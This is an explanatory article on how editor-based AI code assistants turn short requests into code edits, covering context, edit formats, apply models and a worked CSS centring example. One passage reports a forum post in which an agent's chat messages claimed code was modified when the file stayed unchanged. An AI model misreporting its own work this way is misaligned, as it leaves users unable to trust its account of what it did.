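# Natural-language code assistance in the editor: how short requests become code, and where they fail

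## Editors, language models and short requests

Natural-language code assistance is the use of a large language model inside a code editor to turn a request in ordinary words, such as "centre this box", into code. The tool, called an assistant, sends the user's request and some of the user's code to a model and shows the result. Professional programmers use assistants to save time, and people who cannot program use them to make software. For both groups, the code can look right and run without doing what the user wanted, and how much this matters depends largely on what the user can check.

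A code editor is a program for writing source code, the text from which a computer builds or runs software. It colours words by their role in the programming language, searches across a project and underlines some mistakes. Many editors also include a terminal, a window for typing commands to the computer. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is widely used. Cursor, an editor designed around AI, began as a modified version of VS Code.

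A language model predicts the next token by computing a probability for each possible one from the tokens so far. Microsoft's *Understand language models* explains that a token can be a word, part of a word, punctuation or another piece of text. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same request can produce different code on different attempts. Because the model is trained on large amounts of text and code, the likely continuation of a programming request is very often a correct program. Microsoft notes that a model cannot execute code or open files directly. It produces text, which the editor may treat as a request for an action, and the editor then performs the action and feeds the result back to the model.

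Context means everything the model receives for one request: the user's words, code, earlier messages, instructions and the results of any tools. Each model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can process at once. If the context leaves out a fact, such as that the box must also be centred on a phone, the model cannot reliably account for it.

Two more terms are easiest to explain with an example. Suppose a web page shows the waiting list for an evening course, and some people have signed up twice. The user selects a function, which is a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result, and types "remove the duplicates". The assistant might answer with this diff, a display of which lines an edit removes (minus) and adds (plus):

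```diff
 def waiting_list(names):
-    return names
+    return sorted(set(names))
```

In Python, the language used here, `set` discards the repeats and `sorted` returns the remaining names as a list in alphabetical order. A test is code that runs the program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. A test for this edit might supply the names Ann, Bob, Ann and expect Ann, Bob, which the new code returns and the old code does not.

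### Four ways of getting help

Autocomplete needs no request. The assistant uses the code around the cursor to propose what might come next, usually in grey text that the user accepts with a key. Since late 2025, Microsoft has called all such proposals in VS Code "inline suggestions", according to its *Explore Agentic Development* (2025). The name also covers proposals for the user's next change elsewhere in the file.

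An instructed edit is a change that a model makes to existing code from a written request, usually with some of the code selected. *Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a function, M(c, I) → c′, in which the model M takes the original code c and the instruction I and returns the modified code c′. An instruction such as "Convert this to an async function", an example from Cursor's help pages, means little without the code that "this" refers to. In VS Code, the user selects some lines, presses a shortcut and types the request, and the editor shows a diff with the choices Keep and Undo. Microsoft's *Inline chat* recommends this feature for quick, targeted edits to visible code, and the separate chat panel for work across several files. Google's internal editor has a similar feature, Transform Code. Its users typically write a single sentence of about 15 words or fewer,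 according to *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025).

In chat, the user exchanges messages with the model in a panel beside the code. The reply may be an explanation, new code or a proposed change. Earlier messages become part of the context for later ones, so the user can correct a request in stages ("no, only on the front page").

An agent can search files, run commands and try again before it answers. Cursor's *Agent mode* describes an assistant that works out which files to read, what to change and how to verify the result. It edits the files as it works, and the user reviews the changes in a diff view and can roll them back. An instructed edit in VS Code typically leaves the user one local diff to review, whereas an agent may leave changes to many files at once. However, the agent may already have run the program and fixed some of its own mistakes.

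The instructed edit is the main subject here. Autocomplete, chat and agents come in where the evidence on short requests comes from them.

### From autocomplete to agents

GitHub released a preview of its assistant Copilot, mainly an autocomplete tool, in 2021. Nam and colleagues call autocomplete the first major win for language models in coding. By late 2023, Cursor and Copilot Chat could both edit code from written instructions. In October 2024, GitHub (2024) presented Copilot Edits, which let the user select several files and type one request for all of them, such as "Add a simple navigation bar to all pages". A year later, GitHub (2025) announced a mode that plans a change step by step before any coding, and sub-agents that take over parts of a task. Autopilot followed in spring 2026. GitHub (2026) describes it as a setting under which agents approve their own actions and retry after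 errors until the task is complete. Cursor's users also shifted from autocomplete to agents. In March 2025, Cursor had 2.5 times as many autocomplete users as agent users, but by April 2026 it had twice as many agent users as autocomplete users, according to company data reported by InfoQ (2026).

The products have kept changing since. SpaceX acquired Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build at the end of November. The editor keeps Cursor's agent harness, the software that connects a model to files and commands (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). SpaceX's coding tool for the terminal shares the new name and now runs on the same harness (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026). Research from before the change calls the editor Cursor. In VS Code, new sessions use Copilot's own harness by default, but users can choose Anthropic's Claude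 Code or OpenAI's Codex instead (Microsoft release notes, collected in Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). A dedicated Agents window lets users manage several agents at once, and since July they have been able to open a redesigned diff view there, next to the conversation (GitHub, 2026).

As agents have spread, some editors have dropped the instructed edit as a separate feature. In Cursor, the shortcut that once opened it now sends the selected lines to the agent. VS Code still has inline chat, but its older edit mode is now behind a setting, according to Microsoft's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026). In the forum thread *Is `inline commands` being deprecated?*, users of Google's Antigravity editor complained that an update had removed its equivalent, which one of them had used more than any other feature.

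People still select some code and type a few words about it. These short requests leave out as much as they ever did, but an agent can look up some of the missing facts in the project, which a model that answered once from the selected lines could not do. Older findings about how people phrase requests should therefore apply better today than older success rates.

### How common instructed edits are

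Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026) write in *Edit, But Verify*, an audit of tests for code-editing models, that instructed editing "accounts for roughly 19% of real-world coding assistant interactions". This figure recurs in research on the subject. They cite Cassano and colleagues, whose count came from a different setting.

Cassano's team searched LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of one million conversations with 25 language models. They found 4,188 conversations with a code-related request, and in 831 of those (19.8%) the user asked for an edit. The team searched for blocks of text formatted as code, which would have missed code pasted without that formatting. They acknowledge that the true number of code-related requests is probably higher.

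These conversations all took place on a public website rather than in a code editor, and *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) notes that the site's users knew they were chatting with language models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that the conversations ran from April to August 2023 on a demonstration page for a model called Vicuna and on Chatbot Arena, where visitors probe and compare models. A visitor to such a site has to paste in code before asking for a change, whereas in an editor the code is already there. That difference alone could make edits more common in editors. On the other hand, the count leaves out autocomplete, which was a large part of what assistants did in 2023.

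The 19% therefore shows that people who discussed code with chatbots in 2023 often wanted existing code changed. It does not measure editor use in any year, let alone in 2026.

The same conversations are better evidence of how people phrase such requests. Cassano and colleagues examined a subset and found that almost all the edit requests were what they call "lazy", meaning short and informal, with little or nothing about the desired solution. One user wrote "change this code to python". Another asked the model to refactor some code (reorganise it without changing what it does), adding only that the logic should stay exactly the same and the result should be as readable as possible.

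### Four meanings of "working code"

When people call code "working", they can mean that it runs, passes the tests, does what the user meant, or is safe to use. Much of the disagreement about how good assistants are comes from switching between these meanings.

The edit to the waiting list runs without an error message and passes its test. The test is respectable by a common standard. It executes every line of the correct solution, fails on the old code and passes on the new, as Cassano and colleagues required of the tests in their own collection of editing problems.

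But suppose Zoe signs up first, then Ann, and then Zoe again by mistake. The edited function returns Ann, Zoe, because it sorts the names alphabetically. The user wanted to remove the repeats and keep the sign-up order, but did not mention the order because waiting lists normally keep it. Another line, `list(dict.fromkeys(names))`, would have done both. The test passes with either line because the names in it, Ann and Bob, are already in alphabetical order.

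"Remove the duplicates" is an underspecified request because several different programs would satisfy it, and the user wants only some of them. The result here is a silent failure, code that runs without an error message but does the wrong thing. A programmer might notice the word `sorted` in the diff. A course organiser who cannot read Python could catch the mistake by comparing the page with the sign-up dates, but would need a reason to check.

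Similarly, a developer at Google selected a loop that kept each existing computer in a list only if its name was not among the new names and its network address was not among the new addresses, and typed "simplify this". The model returned shorter code that behaved differently, which Nam and colleagues say was probably not what the developer intended. The edit the developer wanted, which the researchers took from a later version of the code, expressed the same logic more compactly.

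Tests can also miss damage outside the requested change. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur describe a problem in which the model has to add a component called Dropout to a neural network. The tests count the Dropout components, so a model could add them correctly, alter an unrelated setting elsewhere in the network and still pass. A faulty test can also reject correct code. In another problem from the same collection, a test treated 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² as equal to 5 instead of 7, and so rejected correct answers from seven models.

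Code can do exactly what the user meant and still be unsafe. If the organiser asks for a page that shows the waiting list with everyone's email address, and the assistant builds it, strangers may be able to read the addresses. Other unsafe code lets an attacker in, or deletes data that nobody has backed up. The risk also depends on where the code runs, since a script that is harmless on its owner's laptop may be dangerous on a public website. Trying the page out may not reveal the problem, because a page that leaks data can look the same as one that does not.

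## How a request becomes an edit in the file

Suppose the organiser of the evening course opens the waiting-list file in VS Code, selects the function and types "remove the duplicates". Before a diff appears, the editor gathers context, the model writes code and other software fits that code into the file. An agent may then run the program and try again. Mistakes can occur at every stage, and only some produce an error message.

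### Gathering the context

For each request to the model, VS Code puts together one long text from seven sources, according to VS Code's *Understand context in AI agents*:

- System instructions, which come with the assistant and define how it should behave.
- Customisations, such as a file in which a team records its coding conventions and the command that runs its tests.
- The user's message, here "remove the duplicates".
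- Conversation history, meaning the earlier messages in the same chat.
- Implicit context, such as the open file or the selected lines.
- Explicit references, which the user adds by typing # and the name of a file, or by attaching a web page or a picture.
- Tool outputs, such as search results, the contents of files and the output of commands.

The user's three words are a tiny part of this text. In Cursor, the text starts with the system instructions and tool descriptions, followed by the conversation and then the user's request, according to Cursor's *Continually improving agent harness*. Keeping the opening the same between requests saves time because the model can reuse work it has already done. VS Code's *April 2025 (version 1.100)* (2025) calls this prompt caching.

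The system instructions can be quite specific. Those of Copilot Chat became public in June 2025, when Microsoft released the code. Willison (2025), in *microsoft/vscode-copilot-chat*, quotes a rule that the model should replace text only if it is sure the text is "unique enough to not cause any issues".

The organiser's request depends heavily on implicit context, since "the duplicates" could be in any list in the project. VS Code's chat panel can send the selected lines automatically, but its Agents window leaves implicit context out by default. Highlighted code can change how often a model succeeds, and users often overestimate how much the model has received. For a web page, a user can click on an element in VS Code's built-in browser and attach it with its styles and a screenshot, according to VS Code's *Add context to chat*, so that "this" in a request such as "centre this" refers to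 a specific element.

An agent can also fetch what the editor did not send. VS Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace* uses the example request "add error handling to the payment service". The agent might search for payment code by meaning, search for the exact words used in existing error handling, trace where the program calls the payment functions, find the related tests and then read the files it needs.

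Searching by meaning requires a semantic index. To build one, software splits the project into chunks, such as functions, and a model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers. In an example from GitLab's *Codebase Semantic Indexing*, a search for "user authentication" can find code that mentions only "login validation". A search for "duplicates" might find `unique_members`, a function elsewhere in the organiser's project that already removes repeats and keeps the order.

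The agent might also miss that function. The index helps it find code but does not put the whole project into each request, and VS Code does not guarantee that the agent will find every relevant file. The index can also lag behind recent changes on the user's computer. If no index is available, the agent can still search for exact words. Every match enters the context, even if the agent never opens the file, so logs and automatically generated files can fill the context window with irrelevant text.

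When a long conversation approaches the limit of the context window, VS Code compacts it by replacing the older messages with a summary. Under the summarising prompt that Willison found in 2025, the summary had to cover the user's goal, the work done, the work still to do and the files involved. It may leave out a remark from an hour earlier, such as "always keep people in sign-up order". Users can start compaction themselves and specify what to keep, as in GitHub's (2026) example, "forget about all variants, except the rust version". The editor also now saves large tool outputs to disk so that compaction does not destroy their details.

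A correction typed into the chat guides later answers only while it remains in the context, because it does not retrain the model. For rules that must last, VS Code recommends custom instructions, which the editor can include in every conversation.

### Writing the code token by token

Let r be the request, c the rest of the context and y the answer, made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. The probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor for each token:

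P(y | r, c) = P(y₁ | r, c) × P(y₂ | r, c, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | r, c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", and multiplying the factors follows from the rules of probability. *Reuse or Generate?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to choose each token. The software can take the most likely token or draw one at random according to the probabilities.

An example with invented numbers shows why early tokens matter. Suppose that after `return` the model gives `sorted` a probability of 0.6 and `list` a probability of 0.3. After `sorted`, the continuation `(set(names))` has a probability of 0.9, so the complete line has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. After `list`, the continuation `(dict.fromkeys(names))`, which keeps the sign-up order, has a probability of 0.5, so that line has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The organiser would get the line that keeps the order about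 one time in seven, or never if the software always picks the most likely token. Adding "keep the sign-up order" to the request changes all these probabilities and could easily make `list` the more likely start.

Many current models write out some reasoning before the code. The question of order may come up there, but the model produces the reasoning tokens in the same way as the code.

Three kinds of training help a model turn a short request into code. During training on code, the model adjusts its probabilities to favour the token that came next in real programs. Much of that code sits beside a short description in ordinary language. For example, programmers who save a change to a shared project usually add a brief message about it. *AiXapply* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that CommitPack, a public collection of such changes, contains 57.7 million of them. A model trained on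 data like this has probably seen many phrases similar to "remove the duplicates", each next to the code that did it.

Training on instructions teaches a model to answer a request with changed code instead of continuing the text. Each training example contains a request, the code before the change and the code after it. One such dataset, InstructCoder, has more than 110,000 examples generated by the older model GPT-3.5.

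When a model is trained on test results, it writes several answers to a problem, a program tests them, and the training makes the answers that pass more probable. Companies also train models on whole sequences of actions. ByteByteGo's *How Cursor Shipped its Coding Agent to Production* describes the pattern as "search first, then edit, then verify".

Where the request leaves something open, the model's probabilities come from similar code in its training data, so it tends to write the most common pattern. Python programmers very often remove repeats with `set`, and a model will often do the same. Training on tests does not correct this if both versions pass, as they do in the test with Ann and Bob. This tendency also makes short requests practical, because the most common pattern is usually what the user wants.

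### Fitting the code into the file

The new code must go into the right place and leave everything else intact. In Visual Studio, Microsoft's larger development environment, Copilot at first used fixed rules to match pieces of the suggestion against pieces of the file. These rules worked only about half the time, according to Microsoft's *Smarter AI Edits in Visual Studio Copilot* (2025). They could fail if the file had changed in the meantime, or if the suggestion overlapped with existing code or lacked a bracket.

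Deciding where to edit is hard for models too. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) tested models that fill in blanks in a text instead of writing from left to right. The models could make several coordinated changes when they were given the places to change, but they lost much of this ability when they had to find the places themselves.

The simplest method is a full rewrite, in which the model writes the entire file again with the change included, so it never has to specify where the change goes. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, add that models practise writing complete, well-formed code in training. However, a one-line change to a 1,000-line file requires 1,000 lines of output, and the model can accidentally alter any of the copied lines.

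In search-and-replace, the model writes out a piece of the old code and the new code that should take its place. For the waiting list, it might send this:

```text
old:     return names
new:     return sorted(set(names))
```

Anthropic's *Text editor tool* requires the old text to match the file exactly, including spaces. It also advises developers to check that the text matches in only one place. If another function in the organiser's file ends with `return names`, an editor that checks for multiple matches rejects the edit, and the model has to send more of the surrounding lines. An editor without this check may change the wrong function without warning. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* describes repeated failures of this kind.

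A search-and-replace edit can fail even when the intended change is correct, because the old text may match more than one place in the file. In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) put known correct edits into search-and-replace form and applied them automatically. Only 81–94% reproduced the correct file, depending on the collection. The old text can also match nowhere. In the forum thread *Come on, man. Failed to edit*, Cursor's agent had read a user's `style.css` file but could not find the line to replace. A reply blamed a new fault in the editing tool.

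A model can also write a diff for a program to apply. The standard format, the unified diff, includes line numbers, which models often get wrong. Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on each format and tested it on five benchmarks. On average, its answers passed the tests on 57% of tasks with full rewrites, but only 14–38% with line-numbered diffs. Diffs that located each change by quoting at least three surrounding lines reached 54%. Replacing whole functions, or using a full rewrite where that was shorter, was as accurate as always using full rewrites and cut cost and waiting time on long code by over 30%.

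The remaining method uses two models. The main model writes only the changed part, with placeholders such as "... existing code ..." for the rest, and a smaller "apply" model writes the complete file. Cursor announced a model for full-file edits at 1,000 tokens per second in May 2024. Continue's *Instant Apply* describes a variant without a second model, in which a program compares the structure of the old and new code to work out what each placeholder stands for.

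Jiang and colleagues compared output formats on 1,637 changes based on real projects. They gave three large models the original file and a finished snippet, so the test measured only how well the models merged the snippet into the file. Each model had one attempt per change.

| Format | Correct merges | Tokens written (average) | Time (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified diff | 56.0–64.9% | 437–462 | 6–14 seconds |
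| Search-and-replace | 74.9–90.5% | 512–926 | 11–28 seconds |
| Full rewrite | 91.6–94.8% | 3,646–3,684 | 36–109 seconds |

The team's own apply model, with 4 billion parameters, merged 93.8% correctly in 1.45 seconds on average. Several of the researchers work for aiXcoder, which uses this model in its product. The team counted a merge as correct only if it matched a reference file, so some harmless differences were counted as errors, and the percentages do not show whether the code works.

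Search-and-replace did better in other comparisons. In *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026), it performed about as well as full rewrites. It used only slightly fewer tokens because the model had to write out so much of the old code. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) found it the best of several diff formats for large models, while small models struggled with all of them.

An agent that receives a "text not found" error can read the file again and send a corrected edit, so a failed match delays the edit but does not spoil the result. This helps explain why agents use compact formats despite their lower accuracy on the first try. Since 2025, VS Code's agent has supported Anthropic's search-and-replace tool for Claude models and a patch format, a kind of diff, for OpenAI's models.

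Models can become too specialized to one edit format. Willison (2026) reports that two newer Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, misused the editing tool of an independent harness called Pi, while older ones did not. Ronacher, a programmer who investigated the errors, suspects that the newer models learned the conventions of Anthropic's own editing tool during training. In his tests, a strict setting that forces the model to follow the format of Pi's tool removed the errors.

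Even when the main model has written the right code and touched nothing else, the apply model can damage another part of the file when it merges the change. Among the errors of aiXcoder's apply model that the team could classify, 36% were changes outside the requested part and 28% were incomplete edits. Others put the right code in the wrong place or changed nothing. On 51 very long inputs, the model's accuracy fell to 65%, and most of the errors were changes outside the requested part. Testers accepted its first attempt in 91 of 100 real development tasks. One reader wrote under Microsoft's post that Copilot still sometimes missed a closing bracket and removed comments unrelated to the task.

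### Using the old file as a draft

Full rewrites would often be too slow without a technique called speculative decoding. Normally, a model needs one pass (a complete run through its calculations) for every token it writes. But it can check many proposed tokens in a single pass, which takes far less time than writing them one by one. Usually a small, fast model proposes these tokens. For an edit, the old file can supply them instead, because most of it will stay the same. Liu found that 74–98% of the tokens in three collections of edited texts belonged to lines copied whole from the original.

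The procedure, as Wang and colleagues describe it, goes roughly like this:

1. The software takes the next stretch of the old file, say 50 tokens, as a draft.
2. In one pass, the model computes what it would have written at each of the 50 positions.
3. The software accepts the draft up to the first token that differs from the model's choice. If all 50 agree, the same pass also yields one new token.
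4. Where the draft differs, the model writes new code until the text matches the old file again. The software then resumes drafting from that point.

If an edit replaces 60 tokens in a 3,000-token file, the 2,940 unchanged tokens need about 59 passes at 50 tokens each, and the 60 new tokens need one pass each. The total is about 120 passes instead of 3,000. The exact number depends on where the changes are, because each one cuts a draft short. The saving in time is somewhat smaller than the saving in passes, because checking 50 tokens takes longer than writing one. Even so, Jiang and colleagues used a related method, which looks up repeated text in the prompt, to cut their apply model's average time from 28.8 seconds to 1.06 seconds on a sample of 165 edits.

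If the software accepts only draft tokens that match the model's first choice, the output is the same as without a draft, so the technique makes a rewrite faster but no more accurate. Looser checking can reduce accuracy. When Wang and colleagues accepted a small model's proposals for the new code unchecked, the success rate on detailed instructions from Cassano's collection fell from 60% to 48%.

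Their largest speedups, over 50-fold, included cases in which one model returned the old code unchanged despite the instruction. This happened much less often with detailed instructions than with short ones.

### Reviewing the edit or running it

After an instructed edit, the user sees a diff. An ordinary program produces the diff, so it shows what changed even if the model describes the edit wrongly. In a 2026 forum post, *Cursor Pro Agent Mode falsely says code was modified*, a user reported that the agent's chat messages sometimes described a change when the file had stayed the same.

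An agent can take several steps before it returns the result. In Anthropic's example, a user reports a syntax error in a file called `primes.py`. The model sends a request to view the file, finds a `for` line missing its colon, and sends a replacement. The software reports that it replaced the text in exactly one place. With permission to run commands, an agent could then run the program or its tests.

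An error message often makes the next attempt much better, because it gives the model information that the original request lacked. Since spring 2025, VS Code's agent has been able to detect new errors after its own edits and propose a further edit. Cursor's first agent, from late 2024, received warnings about likely mistakes after every edit, because the models of that time were poor at choosing what to look at.

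The loop usually ends when the checks pass and the model requests no further action, so a mistake that the checks do not cover goes unnoticed. The line `sorted(set(names))` passes its test, so nothing would prompt an agent to try again. The agent could write more tests, but if it overlooked the order of the names when writing the code, it will probably overlook it in the tests as well.

The table lists the main points at which a request can go wrong and what the user would notice.

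| Stage | What can go wrong | What the user would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the context | The selected code or a relevant file is missing, or the index is out of date | A plausible edit that ignores other parts of the project, or a change to the wrong thing |
| Compacting a long conversation | The summary omits an earlier instruction | The assistant breaks a rule that it followed before |
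| Writing the code | The commonest pattern fills a gap in the request | Often nothing, because the code runs |
| Search-and-replace | The old text matches nowhere | An error message, a delay while the agent retries, or an unchanged file |
| Search-and-replace | The old text matches in several places | A refused edit, or a change to the wrong function in the diff |
| Full rewrite or apply model | Unrelated lines change, or part of the edit is missing | Unexpected lines in the diff, or a feature that only half works |
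| Reviewing the diff | The user does not read it or cannot understand it | Nothing until the program misbehaves |
| Running and retrying | The checks do not cover what the user meant | A report that all tests passed, and a program that does the wrong thing |

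## A worked example: centring an element on a web page

The request "remove the duplicates" left out one fact that mattered, the order of the names. "Centre this" leaves out at least three, and the right code also depends on the rest of the page. However, anyone can check the position of a box by looking, at least on their own screen, which they can't do for the order of a list.

### What the request can mean

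On a web page, HTML describes the content as nested elements, such as headings, links and `div`s, which are general-purpose containers. CSS controls how the elements look, through rules that select elements and set properties such as width and colour. The browser uses both to work out a rectangular box for each element. MDN's *Block and inline layout in normal flow*, part of a reference site for web developers, distinguishes block boxes, which follow one another down the page, from inline boxes, which sit within a line of text.

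Suppose the organiser's sign-up page contains a gold notice, 200 pixels wide, inside a container 600 pixels wide:

```html
<main class="content">
  <div class="notice">Course full</div>
</main>
```

```css
.content { width: 600px; }
.notice  { width: 200px; background: gold; }
```

The notice sits at the left edge of the container. The organiser selects it and types "centre this", which leaves three things open:

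- Whether to centre the words inside the gold box or the box itself.
- Whether to centre horizontally, vertically or both.
- If the box should move, whether to centre it in its container or in the browser window. *center a div* gives dialogs and banners as examples of elements that belong in the middle of the window.

That makes nine readings, three for the words and six for the box, and each can be written in valid CSS. The most common is probably centring the box horizontally in its container.

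### Five methods and their arithmetic

The rules below come mainly from MDN and from the CSS 2.2 specification of W3C, a standards body for the web. The shortest method is `text-align`:

```css
.notice { text-align: center; }
```

This centres the words in the gold box but does not move the box. The property aligns inline content within a block but, as *text-align* explains, does not align block elements. Moving the rule to `.content` would centre the text of every paragraph in the container but leave the gold box at the left, because elements inside the container inherit the property. The rule does centre inline elements, which include images by default.

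Automatic margins move the box:

```css
.notice { margin-left: auto; margin-right: auto; }
```

For a block in the normal flow of the page, W3C requires these widths to add up:

left margin + left border + left padding + width + right padding + right border + right margin = width of the containing block

The containing block is the inside of `main`. If both margins are `auto`, the browser makes them equal. The notice has no border or padding, so with a margin of m on each side, m + 200 + m = 600. Each margin is therefore 200 pixels.

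The same equation explains how the method fails. If the notice had no set width, both margins would become zero and the notice would stretch to 600 pixels. If it were 700 pixels wide, it would start at the left edge and extend 100 pixels past the right edge. Automatic margins also become zero on inline elements and on floated ones, which sit at one side while text flows around them. The browser shows no error message in any of these cases.

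Flexbox is a newer layout system whose rules go on the container. MDN's *Center an element* uses these lines to centre one box inside another in both directions:

```css
.content {
  display: flex;
  justify-content: center;  /* horizontal */
  align-items: center;      /* vertical */
}
```

The free space is 600 − 200 = 400 pixels, so the notice again gets 200 pixels on each side. But the rules rearrange everything in the container, so if `main` also held a heading and a sign-up form, all three would now sit side by side. Setting `flex-direction: column` keeps them stacked but swaps the directions of the two alignment properties, so `justify-content` alone would centre the notice vertically. According to moderncss.dev's *The Complete Guide to Centering in CSS*, this swap is a frequent source of mistakes.

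Grid, another layout system, needs only two lines:

```css
.content { display: grid; place-items: center; }
```

`place-items` sets alignment in both directions at once, as web.dev's *Super centered* explains. By default, the container's contents stay stacked, each in its own row. But the heading and the form would also move to the middle, and a form that used to fill the container could shrink to the width of its own contents.

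The oldest of the methods for centring in both directions takes the notice out of the normal flow and places it by coordinates:

```css
.content { position: relative; }
.notice {
  position: absolute;
  top: 50%;
  left: 50%;
  transform: translate(-50%, -50%);
}
```

The line `left: 50%` puts the left edge of the notice at the 300-pixel mark, so the notice covers pixels 300 to 500 and its middle is at 400, 100 pixels too far right. The transform corrects this because percentages in `translate` refer to the element's own size, as Hyring's *How to Center a Div in CSS* notes. Half of the notice's 200-pixel width is 100 pixels, so the notice moves back to pixels 200 to 400.

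The percentages in `left` and `top` refer to the nearest enclosing element that has a `position` of its own, so `.content` needs `position: relative`. If no enclosing element has one, W3C's rules use a rectangle the size of the browser window. In a window 1,200 pixels wide, the notice would then be centred at 600 pixels instead of 300. Absolute positioning also means that the notice takes up no space in the layout, so it can cover other content. With grid, the element stays in the flow, which *Center a Div in CSS with place-items* counts as an advantage.

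A container is normally only as tall as its content, which leaves no room for vertical centring. If the notice is 40 pixels tall and alone in `main`, then `main` is also 40 pixels tall, and the space above the notice is (40 − 40) / 2 = 0. Someone who copies only the flexbox or grid centring lines will therefore see no vertical change. With a container height of 400 pixels, the space would be (400 − 40) / 2 = 180 pixels. MDN gives its example container a height for this reason, and web.dev marks the height in its example "Just for parent demo size".

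The absolute method does worse on the same page. Since the notice no longer takes up space, `main` shrinks to zero height, and the transform pushes the notice up by half its height. If `main` is at the top of the page, the upper half of the notice disappears.

### Where the deciding facts are

*CSS Centering* points out that all the methods look identical in a demonstration with a single element. On a real page, each method depends on a different fact, which the lines the user selected may not include.

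| Method | What decides whether it works | Where the model could find it |
|---|---|---|
| `text-align` | Whether the selected element is inline or block | Usually in the selected HTML, but a `display` rule elsewhere can change it |
| Automatic margins | Whether the element is a block in normal flow with a width smaller than its container's | In the element's own CSS rules, which may be spread over several files, and in the container's |
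| Flexbox | What else the container holds, and in which direction it arranges its contents | In the HTML and CSS of the container |
| Grid | What else the container holds, and whether those elements should move too | Partly in the HTML of the container, partly only in the user's intentions |
| Absolute position with a transform | Which enclosing element has a `position` | In the CSS of any enclosing element, up to the whole page |
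| Any vertical centring | Whether the container is taller than its content | In the CSS if it sets a height, otherwise only in the browser |

An agent can find most of this in the project's files, but some facts exist only after the browser has laid out the page. A container's height can depend on the text length, the font and the window width. When several rules set the same property, the browser determines which one applies.

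### Pages that break on another screen

The organiser can see that the notice is in the middle of the page without reading any CSS, but this checks the page at only one window size. On a phone with a screen 400 pixels wide, the container would still be 600 pixels wide and the notice would cover pixels 200 to 400 of it. The notice would therefore sit against the right edge of the screen until the visitor scrolled or zoomed out. With `max-width: 600px` in place of `width: 600px`, the container could shrink to 400 pixels, and the automatic margins would be 100 pixels each.

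Faults of this kind are common in generated pages. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Does It Render Everywhere?*, had eight AI tools and models rebuild 60 web pages from pictures of them. They opened each result in nine combinations of device and browser, from Chrome on Windows to Safari on an iPhone. Two experienced annotators compared how each page appeared in each combination with how it appeared in Chrome on Windows, looking for visible faults such as overlapping or missing elements. They did not count sensible rearrangements for small screens.

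Of 203 generated pages, 139 (68%) had at least one fault, compared with 24 of 60 pages written by people (40%). Nearly all the affected pages failed only when the device changed. 1% of the generated pages failed only when the browser changed on a desktop computer.

The researchers then read the code of the 139 faulty pages. Some pages had more than one cause.

| Cause | Pages | What happens |
|---|---|---|
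| Missing or misused viewport setting | 64 | The phone lays out the page at desktop width and shrinks it |
| No permission to wrap | 41 | Elements stay on one line even if the screen is too narrow |
| Fixed widths or other dimensions | 27 | Content sticks out or does not adapt |
| Fixed image sizes | 14 | Pictures stretch |
| Hidden elements | 3 | Something disappears on the phone, with no other way to reach it |
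| Differences between browsers | 2 | Styling or spacing changes |

The viewport setting is a line of HTML that tells a phone to use its own width for the layout. Without it, a phone with a 400-pixel screen might lay out the page as if it had 1,000 pixels and shrink the result to fit, so that 16-pixel text appears at 6.4 pixels. A search for keywords such as `flex` and `grid` found code for adapting to different screens in 97.5% of the generated pages, but the code was incomplete or wrong. This failure is silent because the page looks finished on a desktop.

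Failure rates varied widely between tools. Of the pages built with v0, a commercial website builder, 5 of 19 failed, compared with 11 of 14 for Cursor. When GPT-5.1 was prompted directly, all 43 of its pages failed, even though they matched the colours of the originals most closely. Looking like the original therefore did not mean that a page would work on a phone.

The comparison with human work is rough because the two groups of pages were not the same. Guo and colleagues also had to discard almost half of the 480 pages the tools produced, because some were blank or broken and others relied on interactive parts such as collapsible menus. A tool that works from a picture starts with no code, whereas someone who asks to move a notice usually has a page that already includes a viewport setting. For short edits, the fixed widths and missing wrapping are the more relevant causes, because a single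 edit can introduce either.

### Edits and repairs without sight of the page

A model that receives only CSS has to guess how the rules combine on the screen. Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues (2026) tested such guesses in *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair*. Their browser extension collects a website's CSS, cuts it down to about 20,000 characters and asks a model for additional rules that would make the site easier to use for people with disabilities. One researcher scored each site before and after on 18 criteria, including the contrast between text and background, the line height, and whether the page fits a window 320 pixels wide.

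Six small models that run on a home computer were each tested on 20 live websites. Ten of the sites had obvious faults and ten had a reputation for being accessible. One model never produced usable CSS. In the other five models' 100 trials, 24 reduced the number of faults, 20 increased it, and 56 left it unchanged. On the accessible sites, 14 trials reduced the number of faults and 14 increased it. No trial removed more than two faults, while the worst added four.

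The models succeeded mainly with font size and line height, which one rule for the whole page can fix. They damaged contrast about as often as they improved it, because contrast depends on which text colour appears on which background, and a list of CSS rules does not show that. Properties that depend on the whole layout, such as whether the page fits a narrow window, almost never improved. The cut-down CSS made matters worse, because a new rule could clash with one the model had never received.

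These models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and were much weaker than those in current assistants. Each also had only one recorded attempt per site. The balance of 24 to 20 could be quite different with a stronger model, but that model would still lack the missing information. Centring needs the same kind of information, about how separate rules combine on a particular page.

Stronger models also struggle to repair pages. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,526 web tasks, 600 of which were repairs. A language model created the repair tasks by adding faults to working pages, such as misaligned elements, overlapping text and unresponsive buttons. The tested models received the code and a deliberately vague description of the problem. Another model scored each answer from the code and from screenshots taken before and after the repair, and its scores agreed closely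 with those of human judges on a sample.

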